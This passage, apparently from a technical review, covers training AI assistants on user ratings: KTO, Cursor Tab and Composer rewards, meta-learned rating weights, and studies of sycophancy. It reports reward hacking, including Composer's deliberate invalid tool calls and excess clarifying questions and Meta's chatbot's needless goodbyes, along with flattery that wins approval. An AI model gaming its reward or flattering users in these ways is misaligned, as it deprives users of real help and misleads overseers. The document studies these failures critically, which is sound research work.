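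The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye too often, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye every turn while the user typed gibberish. In one sample conversation, it replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

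These goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. The aggressive version added "bye" to about two more messages in every hundred, and if each had twice the usual chance of a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. Much of the remaining increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that the team noticed throughout, which is harder to call cheating. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

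Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading conversations, because the Love rate was rising and gave no sign of a problem. They suggest a future version reward hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. If the two scores are added, a charming enough answer can score well even when it is unhelpful.

### Training directly on yes/no labels

Training a separate reward model takes a lot of computation, and so does having the assistant write new answers for it to score. Direct methods skip both steps and adjust the assistant using stored feedback. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs comparisons between pairs of answers, which users rarely provide. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for single answers marked desirable or undesirable.

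They took the idea from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky describe how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For each suggestion, KTO calculates how much more likely the model has become to make it since training began:

r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

It compares r with a reference point z₀, which measures how far the model has moved from π_ref in general. *SLIME* (2026) gives the loss in a convenient form:

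loss for an approved suggestion = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

loss for a rejected suggestion = λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

The loss is low when approved suggestions have become more likely than the reference point and rejected ones less likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much approvals and rejections count, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens out.

With β = 0.1 and both weights equal to 1, every suggestion has a loss of 0.5 before the model changes. If an approved suggestion becomes 20 times as likely, r is about 3 and its loss falls to 0.43. But the model might have made that text 20 times as likely after any request, for example by learning a stock phrase. KTO detects this by pairing each request with the answer to another request in the same small batch and measuring how much more likely these mismatched answers have become. If they too are 20 times as likely, z₀ is also about 3 and the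 loss stays at 0.5, so the loss falls only if the model learns which answers suit which requests.

The weights are useful when one kind of label is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D times the number of approved suggestions is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of rejected ones. A company with 12 thumbs up and 24 thumbs down would set λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 2 and 3. The rule stops the more common label from dominating, but it does not correct for selection bias, because it uses only the ratings the company received.

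KTO did well in the team's experiments. They trained a model, Zephyr, on a public collection of rated answers and tested it on school mathematics problems. It solved 53.5% of them after KTO, compared with 40.0% after DPO, and still solved 50.0% when KTO used only one answer from each pair. With another model, KTO outperformed DPO even after the team discarded 90% of the approved answers. However, the team made the yes/no labels by splitting existing preference pairs, and GPT-4 judged many of the comparisons. The results may not carry over to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which come from a small and unusual group of users.

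KTO also learns little from suggestions whose r is far from the reference point, because the curve is almost flat there. An accidental thumbs up on an answer that the model has learned to avoid therefore has little effect, but so does a correct label that contradicts what the model has learned. The method offers no obvious protection when many users approve of the same attractive but wrong answer, since that mistake doesn't look like an outlier.

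*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes another direct method, which uses the reason for a failure when the user has written one down. The model receives the user's follow-up message along with the original request, and training moves the answers it gives without that message towards those it would give with it. Training on WildChat conversations this way improved the model's instruction-following, whereas Liu and colleagues had mixed results from the same collection when another model wrote the replacement answers.

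### Policy gradients and Cursor Tab

A model trained on stored ratings learns from suggestions that an older version made. Cursor instead deploys a model to users, observes what they do with its suggestions, and updates it within hours.

Cursor's Tab model predicts a developer's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Often nobody could guess what the developer will do next, and the best response is to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter, like the one Jain describes that an outside programmer found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It used eleven inputs to score each suggestion and hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to show nothing.

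Jain illustrates the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward will show a suggestion in those cases and otherwise show nothing. The same reasoning works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. If rejection carried no penalty, showing a suggestion would never earn less than showing nothing, so the model would learn to interrupt constantly. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of showing more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

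To increase this reward, Cursor uses a policy-gradient method. Let s be the situation, a the model's action (a particular suggestion, or none), R(s, a) the reward and J(θ) the average reward with parameters θ. Then

∇J(θ) = average of ∇log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)

The gradient, written ∇, is the change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest. For each suggestion in the log, the company computes the change that would make it more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward. An accepted suggestion moves the parameters towards making the same suggestion again with a strength of 0.75, and a rejected one moves them away with a strength of 0.25. If accepted suggestions earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0, this would be the same as training the model to imitate the accepted suggestions among its latest ones.

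The formula comes from differentiating the average reward with respect to the parameters θ. In a given situation, the average reward is the sum over all possible actions of π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a). The parameters affect how often the model takes each action but not how a user reacts to it, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π × R. By the chain rule, ∇π equals π × ∇log π, so the gradient is also the average of ∇log π × R over the actions the model takes. Cursor can estimate that average from its log, without knowing how users would have reacted to suggestions they never saw.

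The average must be over the current model's actions, which is why on-policy data matter. If last week's version suggested a loop 90% of the time and a library function 10% of the time, and the current version does the reverse, last week's log contains nine times as many reactions to the loop, which the model now rarely suggests. The company could multiply each reaction by the new probability divided by the old one, which is 9 for the library function and 1/9 for the loop. This is inverse-propensity weighting again, with the same weaknesses when a probability is tiny or zero. Cursor avoids most of the problem by updating the model quickly. When Jain wrote in September 2025, the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect data for the next update.

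Even fresh data do not fully meet the formula's assumption that the situations do not depend on the model. In a code editor, the situations partly depend on it, because an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code in the model's next input.

Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. The total number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 79 instead of 100 and still accept about 25. They would reject about 54 instead of 75, which is a real benefit for anyone who finds unwanted suggestions distracting.

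GitHub has published comparable figures for its next edit suggestions. Each row compares a new model with its predecessor, and the last column is the product of the two changes, assuming the number of requests stayed the same.

| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
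| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub describes training on recorded edits and a grader's scores, then using live acceptance to choose between finished models. Its May and November results still look much like Cursor's, so the figures alone do not show that training on live ratings works better. Of the four releases, only GitHub's in April clearly got developers to accept more suggestions overall.

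Acceptance is also what Cursor trained the model to increase. A higher acceptance rate shows that the training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence that developers wrote better code or finished sooner. The model can raise its acceptance rate by making better suggestions or by making none in difficult situations, where a good one might have been most valuable.

### Composer's five-hour loop

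In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor had extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands to carry out a whole request. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Software converts users' reactions into rewards, and the company uses them to calculate an update to all the model's parameters. It then tests the new checkpoint, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. If nothing has become significantly worse, the checkpoint goes to users. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Jackson and colleagues argue that with older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

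In a comparison Cursor reports among users of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and answers arrived 10.3% faster. These too are company figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. Faster answers may have prevented some of the complaints. The first two measures may also be close to what the model was trained on. Cursor doesn't publish its full reward, but Cursor's *continually improving agent harness* describes two similar measures as its main tests of an agent's work: a "Keep Rate" for code that remains after fixed intervals, and a language model that reads users' replies.

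Composer also learned two ways to get better rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Training can produce this without any intention, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as deliberate. If an agent fails a hard task four times in five, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the average reward for a genuine attempt is −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Broken calls never enter the calculation, so nothing makes them less likely. Since the probabilities add up to one, broken calls take up some of the share that genuine attempts lose. Cursor fixed the problem by including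 broken calls as negative examples.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and without a correction the number of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

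This resembles the choice in Cursor Tab between showing a suggestion and showing nothing. There, the company deliberately set the reward for showing nothing to 0 and chose the threshold. In Composer, the model learned to avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question, and nobody had decided how often it should do that. The exploit could improve one of the company's published measures, because users will probably keep more of an agent's edits if it edits only when the task is easy.

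### Whether real users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live reactions gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that exploits the scoring in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get something done and are less forgiving, so each exploit effectively becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

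Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty, and neither company's experience supports the argument very well. Composer's users could see that it was asking questions instead of editing, yet the reward kept favouring the questions until Cursor's monitoring detected the change. Meta's users could see the needless goodbyes, yet the chatbot that produced most of them received the most hearts. So besides seeing a fault, users have to react to it, and the reward has to count that reaction against the behaviour that caused it.

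Developers can also catch some reward hacking in simulated tasks, which weakens the argument. The Indian Express, in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), reported that Cursor had trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. The company acknowledged that this had led to more reward hacking, and said it had found and diagnosed the problems with automated monitoring tools.

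The argument fails completely where users cannot notice the fault. In Kongsilp's service test, customers gave thanks for failed jobs. The software interpreted those thanks correctly, so interpreting the same reactions better would not have helped. Coding agents are also making faults harder to notice. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) contrasts tools that complete individual lines, which developers can oversee in detail, with agents such as Cursor's that work through a codebase on their own. A developer who accepts a one-line completion has probably read it, but one who asks for a change across a dozen files may check that the program runs and miss a security flaw. The flawed code would stay in place and draw no complaint, so both measures Cursor reports would count it as a success.

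## Meta-learning which ratings to trust and how to adapt to each user

Cursor's engineers decided by hand how much a rejected suggestion should count against Cursor Tab, and Meta's team chose the weight of a heart reaction the same way. In strict meta-learning, an outer loop makes these choices by checking how well the assistant does after training with them. The outer loop can learn a weight for each rating, the reward itself, or a starting point from which the assistant adapts to a new user.

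### The two-level problem

Suppose a company has many ratings, and ℓᵢ(θ) is the assistant's loss on rating i. Each rating gets a weight wᵢ, which says how much it counts in training. The inner loop fits the assistant to the weighted ratings:

θ*(w) = the θ that minimises the sum, over all ratings i, of wᵢ × ℓᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then chooses the weights:

w* = the w, with no negative weights, that minimises L_target(θ*(w))

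L_target is the fitted assistant's loss on a separate target, such as a small set of audited outcomes. The target data influence the assistant only through the weights w. The outer loop can also learn a starting point or a reward by adjusting θ₀ (the parameters before training) or η (the numbers that define the reward) instead of w.

Solving this exactly would require training a complete assistant for every possible set of weights. Practical methods instead estimate how a small change in each weight would alter the target loss after some training, sometimes only a single step.

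### A starting point for new users

A new user might leave only five or ten ratings. A model trained on those alone would memorise them, while a model that ignored them would treat the newcomer like everyone else. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a general method for learning from so few examples, known as MAML. They tested it on tasks such as recognising images, but one can also treat each user as a task. The inner loop takes one or more steps on the user's first few ratings:

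θᵢ = θ₀ − α∇Lᵢ(θ₀)

The outer loop measures the adapted model on other ratings from the same user, and moves the shared starting point to reduce the total loss across users:

θ₀ ← θ₀ − β∇(the sum, over users i, of Lᵢ(θᵢ))

α and β are the step sizes. The second gradient is with respect to θ₀, so it accounts for how the starting point affects the adaptation.

The best starting point for adaptation can be quite different from the best compromise without it. In an invented example, the assistant has one parameter, whose ideal value is 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Ana's loss is the squared distance from her ideal, and Ben's is a quarter of the squared distance from his. If the assistant never adapts, a value of 0.2 gives the lowest combined loss. With α = 0.4, one step takes the assistant 80% of the way to Ana's ideal but only 20% of the way to Ben's. The best starting point is then 0.8, closer to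 Ben's ideal, because Ana's ratings move the assistant much faster than Ben's do. After one step, the combined loss is 0.032 when starting from 0.8 and 0.104 when starting from 0.2.

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model to each user without any gradient step. The model's prompt includes the user's earlier choices between pairs of answers, and training adjusts the model to better predict that user's other choices from them. In a variant, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer.

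Choices from real people are expensive to collect, so the team invented 1,500 people of various ages, locations and genders, and had GPT-4o choose answers for them. When a description was too vague to settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description to keep later choices consistent. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and tested it on new simulated users and questions. An automated judge compared its answers with those of the original model.

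| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Original model, shown the user's earlier choices | 63.2% |
| Ordinary preference training (IPO, a relative of DPO) | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description first | 90.3% |
| Original model, given the true description | 90.9% |

Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 real people and asked each of them 11 questions. FSPO's answers won 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% of comparisons with a model that had learned to imitate a varied set of answers. These results are encouraging for a model that learned from imaginary people, but they don't show how much the personalisation helped, because neither opponent had received ordinary preference training. In the simulation, a model with that training beat the original model 72.4% of the time, apparently without using any of the user's earlier choices.

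Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, did compare a personalised method with ordinary preference training, using stored choices from real people. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, predicts which answer a user will prefer. It gives every user the same two scoring functions, φ₁ and φ₂, and learns how to combine them for user u:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 × φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 × φ₂(x, y)

The inner loop adjusts only the two weights, so it can memorise little. The outer loop learns the starting weights and the scoring functions, with extra emphasis on users whose choices the model predicts badly.

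On PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,287 users, the method predicted 65.3% of choices, compared with 64.4% for a reward model that treated everyone alike. On choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with up to 100 training examples per person, it predicted 69.6%, compared with 67.8%. Part of these small gains came from building on a newer pretrained model. With the older model that most of the competing methods used, it predicted 64.9% on PRISM and 68.8% on the Reddit summaries.

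The learned starting point still mattered. When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights without it, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, which is worse than ignoring who the user was. For the hardest tenth of users, the full method was right only about 38% of the time. Some of that is chance. Each user had only about three test conversations, so the lowest-scoring tenth will include people whose few conversations happened to be hard to predict.

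### Weights for unreliable ratings

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for who leaves a rating, but leaves wrong ratings as they are. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, proposed choosing weights by checking each training example against a small trusted set. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on rating i and g_v the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. One training step with weights wᵢ gives

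θ′ = θ − α × (the sum, over ratings i, of wᵢ × gᵢ)

For a small step, increasing the weight on rating i changes the trusted loss at a rate of −α × (g_v · gᵢ). The dot product g_v · gᵢ multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds the results. If the dot product is positive, learning from the rating also reduces the trusted loss. The method uses the dot product as the rating's weight and replaces negative values with zero.

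If a model has two parameters and the trusted gradient is (1, 0), a rating with gradient (0.8, 0.6) gets a weight equal to the dot product of the two gradients, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. A rating with gradient (−0.5, 0.9) has a dot product of −0.5, so its weight is zero. Ren and colleagues then divide the weights by their total, which turns 0.8 and 0 into 1 and 0. If α is 0.1, the weighted step reduces the trusted loss by about 0.08. Giving both ratings a weight of one half would reduce it by only 0.015, because the second rating would cancel much of the first one's effect.

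A sincere, accurate rating can still get a weight of zero. This might happen to a rating of a poem if the trusted set contains only code.

The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after changing 40% of the labels to a single category. With ten correctly labelled images for each of the ten categories, the method raised accuracy from 59.5% to 86.7%. But most of the improvement came from having the trusted images. A model trained on the bad labels, stopped early and then fine-tuned on the same 100 trusted images reached 85.2%.

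The pattern of label errors also made a big difference. When Ren and colleagues spread the errors at random over all the categories, random weights reached 86.1%, close to the 86.9% from learned weights. When all the errors pointed to one category, random weights reached only 69.5%. The second case is more relevant to an assistant whose users tend to overrate the same kind of answer.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, worked out what ideal weights would do in preference training. Suppose that, for a certain pair of answers, a share η of people truly prefer A, but the ratings record a preference for A with probability q. Ordinary DPO learns the log-odds of the recorded preference, log(q/(1 − q)). If ratings for A have weight g⁺ and ratings for B have weight g⁻, training instead learns

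log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g⁺/g⁻)

The right ratio g⁺/g⁻ is therefore the true odds divided by the recorded odds. If 60% of people truly prefer the careful answer but only 40% of ratings favour it, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, so ratings in favour of the careful answer should count 2.25 times as much as the others. Qu and colleagues prove that the two-level problem finds the right ratio if the trusted labels are correct, every pair has some chance of entering the trusted set, and that chance does not depend on which answer is truly preferred. They also assume that the outer loop has the true preferences for every pair, but a small trusted set covers only a few.

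A company that collects new ratings every day also needs weights for examples the outer loop has never seen. It can learn a rule that calculates them. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes an early version, by Shu and colleagues in 2019, in which the weight depends on how badly the model currently predicts an example.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned a rule that weights each rating based on the text of the request and both answers. They used about 155,000 choices from Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. A rule learned on about 45,000 of those choices improved reward models trained on the full collection, including models up to 14 times larger than the one used to learn the rule. Daily reweighting could therefore take little compute. But a rule learned on last month's ratings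 could fail if the assistant has since learned a new way to please people, because the old ratings would contain no evidence of it.

They also learned a separate weight for each of the 155,000 choices, to see whether ordinary visitors' votes could train a reward model for science, mathematics and programming. With equal weights, the loss on test questions was 0.663, hardly better than the 0.693 of a model that gives each option a 50% chance in every comparison. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557. Choosing weights by their effect on only the next training step, as Ren and colleagues had done, worked much worse than choosing them by their effect over a longer stretch of training.

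With a limited supply of trusted comparisons, Driss and colleagues got the lowest test loss by reserving 250 of them for choosing the weights and adding the rest to the ordinary training data. This beat training directly on all the trusted comparisons for every amount they tried.

### Learning the reward

The outer loop can also decide what to reward. Suppose an assistant's reward is a weighted sum of several signals, such as whether the user accepted a suggestion, whether the text was still there five minutes later, and whether the user complained. Let J_k(θ) be the average value of signal k, and η_k its weight. One step of reinforcement learning gives

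θ′ = θ + α × (the sum, over signals k, of η_k × ∇J_k(θ))

If Q(θ′) is the audited quality of the updated assistant, the chain rule gives

∂Q/∂η_k = α × ∇Q(θ′) · ∇J_k(θ)

This is the same kind of dot product as before, calculated for a whole type of signal instead of a single rating. A signal gains weight if training on it also improves audited quality. If more acceptance would move the parameters in the direction (0.2, 1), more retention would move them in the direction (0.7, 0.1), and better quality lies in the direction (1, 0), then the dot products with quality are 0.2 for acceptance and 0.7 for retention. The weight on retention should therefore rise 3.5 times as fast as the weight on acceptance.

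Researchers call this a meta-gradient because it passes through the training step. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) applies the idea over an agent's "lifetime" of many training steps. The agent learns from an invented reward, which the outer loop adjusts to increase the true return over that lifetime. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) learns the training objective itself and tests the method on 57 Atari games. Some later methods need less access to the agent. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives an update that requires only samples of the agent's behaviour.

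The closest parallel to an assistant is in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), which used simulated robots. The outer loop had detailed information about each robot's progress while learning the reward. New robots then trained with only that learned reward and a success-or-failure signal, yet they succeeded more often than robots trained with detailed hand-designed rewards. A company might similarly use expensive audits to learn how to interpret users' reactions, then rely mainly on the reactions. But a simulator records whether each attempt succeeded, at no cost, whereas nobody ever finds out whether most of an assistant's suggestions helped.

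### The choice of target

The outer loop can correct a bias in the ratings only if its target does not share that bias. In the earlier invented example, users approve confident suggestions more often than careful ones, although the careful ones help more often. The assistant starts with half of each and learns to imitate the approved suggestions. The outer loop can choose how much approved confident suggestions count compared with approved careful ones. After one round of training, the results are:

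| Outer target | Confident suggestions | Approved | Truly helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 57% | 58.5% | 51.5% |
| Audited outcomes | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Later approval | 100% | 65% | 45% |

The outer loop gives confident suggestions no weight when its target is audited outcomes. If the target is later approval, it gives careful suggestions no weight, and the assistant ends up less helpful than it would have been without meta-learning. Equal weights would eventually produce the same result, but the share of confident suggestions would take nine rounds to pass 90%, compared with one round under the outer loop. An outer loop that targets later approval can also favour changing what people approve of, if that raises later approval.

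Setting some ratings aside does not solve the problem. Held-out ratings show whether a model has memorised its training data, but they come from the same users with the same blind spots. Most of the methods above use held-out preferences or something similar as their target:

| Method | Outer target | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | The same user's other choices | Simulated users, then 50 people |
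| Cai and colleagues | The same user's other choices | Stored choices from real people |
| Driss and colleagues, expert requests | Other visitors' votes on Arena | Stored votes |
| Driss and colleagues, science and code | Qualified annotators and answers checked for correctness | Stored votes and annotations |
| Qu and colleagues, practical version | The model's agreement with itself | Stored choices with random errors added |
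| Ren and colleagues | Correctly labelled images | Images with wrong labels added |

The public evidence consists of benchmarks, simulations and one small study with people. None of it comes from a deployed assistant that kept learning from its own users, though companies may be using such methods without publishing the results.

Two rows in the table use the same method and much the same training data, but different targets. For science and code, Driss and colleagues used a target that could, in principle, expose votes for attractive wrong answers. For expert requests, they used more votes from Arena's visitors, so the learned weights could remove careless votes but would keep a mistake that most visitors make. They also chose weights to make a reward model rank chatbots in the same order as the visitors' votes did. Across nine tests on chatbots left out of the training, the median rank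 correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. This is an impressive result if the votes are right, but it also means the reward model more closely reproduces any tendency visitors have to overrate charming chatbots.

Qu and colleagues' practical method chooses weights without trusted labels. It translates a request into Chinese and back, then checks whether the model still prefers the same answer. The outer loop favours weights that make the model's judgements consistent. In several of their tests, this did as well as or better than choosing weights with a trusted set. But these tests don't show that trusted labels are unnecessary, because the errors were random flips of 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. Most ratings were still right, so a consistent model would tend to agree with the majority. The consistency check would not catch a model that always prefers flattery. Even with random errors, the method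 worked less well as they became more common. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, correct labels received an average weight of 0.72 and wrong ones 0.33. On general conversations with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the method could barely distinguish them.

Even with an independent target, someone must choose what to measure. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) learned weights for a reward model using five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Changing the importance of each criterion changed the trade-offs between them. Someone has to decide that correctness matters more than length, since the outer loop cannot determine this without a further target.

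If a company audits only suggestions that drew complaints, a false answer that pleased its user can never enter the trusted set, which breaks one of the conditions in Qu and colleagues' proof. Small audits also give imprecise estimates. If half of 100 audited suggestions helped, the estimated success rate has a standard error of five percentage points. An outer loop that compares many weightings on those 100 suggestions will probably find one that looks several points better by luck.

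### Learning a user's weakness for flattery

Personalisation makes the target harder to choose, because some differences between users are legitimate preferences and others are weaknesses. A user might rate four pairs of answers and each time choose the one that praises their business plan. They may like a warm tone, or they may dislike hearing that the plan has a flaw, and four choices cannot show which. If the outer target is the user's next choice, training doesn't reward telling these explanations apart, because agreeing with the plan wins approval either way. Across many users, the outer loop can learn that a few such choices predict that agreement will win approval.

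Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce users' biases and create echo chambers. They limited their experiments to matters such as travel preferences, where they expected little harm, and did nothing specific to prevent the problem.

The available evidence on personalised flattery comes mainly from studies of what assistants know about a user, not of meta-learned rewards. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that giving assistants a stored profile of the user was associated with more agreement in most of the models it examined. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it was bad at building profiles. FSPO similarly puts information about the user into the prompt, but it also trains the model to use that information to win the user's approval, which could make the effect stronger. None of the experiments above tested whether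 it does.

A test would have to distinguish justified agreement from agreement that merely pleases the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) offers one way to do this with SycoDrift, a test that labels each user claim by whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with long-term memory, includes questions with factual errors related to the user's profile, false claims about what the user said earlier, and moral disputes in which the assistant might always take the user's side. Running such tests before and after a model adapts to a user's ratings would show whether the ratings had made it more sycophantic.

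A company could also limit what the ratings can change. In a reward like the one Cai and colleagues use, personal weights could apply only to scoring functions for length, tone and level of detail, while a separate score for correctness kept the same weight for everyone. A user's thumbs-up could then make the assistant warmer or briefer without directly lowering the reward for telling that user about a mistake. The separation would be imperfect because a very brief answer may leave out any mention of the mistake.

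## Why sincere ratings miss quality, and whether waiting for the outcome helps

Most users who click thumbs up mean it, but they can still be wrong about whether a suggestion served them. They may rate it before they can see the result, think an answer is good because it agrees with them, or misjudge how much the assistant helped. Filtering out careless and dishonest ratings removes none of these errors. Asking people later, when they know how things turned out, corrects only some of them and can give an assistant new ways to get good ratings without helping.

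### Agreement that feels like quality

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where strangers decide who was at fault. The strangers had blamed the person asking, and each participant read an AI reply that either defended that person or agreed with the strangers. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

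Participants in both experiments rated the agreeing version's answers about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted it 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Meanwhile, it made them 62% more certain that they were in the right in the imagined disputes and 25% more certain in the real ones. It also made them less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones.

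The quality ratings differ by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. But a company that chose between the two versions by average rating would pick the agreeing one, and collecting more ratings would make the company more confident in that choice.

Both experiments compared agreement with disagreement, so part of the 9% may come from participants marking down criticism rather than rewarding flattery. In the live conversations, no outsider knew who was right, and a chatbot that finds every participant's behaviour unjustified will sometimes be unfair. The imagined disputes are better evidence that raters made a mistake, because a crowd of uninvolved people had reached the opposite verdict.

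Some participants described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair", about as often as other participants said this of the disagreeing one, so they did not seem to think they were giving up good advice for comfort. Stanford University (2026) quotes the senior author, Dan Jurafsky, as saying that users know models flatter them. They may know this in general and still not recognise flattery in the answer they are reading.

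Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment with 801 participants when *Science* published the work under the same title, bringing the total to 2,405. They told some of these participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The label did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so reminding users that they are talking to a machine probably would not help much.

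*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, in which 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeing chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

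In a separate experiment with 391 people, the agreeing chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. So people can distinguish comfort from information if a survey asks about each, but a thumbs-up combines both in one rating.

Asking whether a conversation was "helpful" does not separate them either. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. Participants who used the agreeing chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than participants who used the neutral one did, and felt more inclined to follow the advice. The team had chosen topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

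People do not reward every form of sycophancy, though. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) asked 877 people to read conversations between a chatbot and someone else. Readers thought better of chatbots that seemed excited to talk and worse of ones that seemed obsequious, for example through excessive flattery. Results for uncritical agreement were mixed. If users react the same way to their own conversations, training on ratings would discourage crude compliments more than uncritical agreement. But people may find flattery harder to dislike when it is aimed at them, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew was overtly sycophantic.

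### Misjudging one's own gains

Someone can read a suggestion carefully, use it, see the result and still misjudge how much it helped, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

Developers can sincerely misjudge whether AI helped them, even after finishing the work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

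Such a developer could honestly approve of one suggestion after another while falling further behind. Waiting would not have corrected the error, because the developers gave their final estimates after doing the work. Only the random assignment provided the comparison needed to reveal it. The developers were wrong about speed itself, although speed is just one part of quality and a developer may reasonably like a tool that makes work slower but less tiring.

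The slowdown finding is dated, and it came from a small group of developers using older tools on code they knew unusually well. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a follow-up. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). A small slowdown is therefore still possible in both groups.

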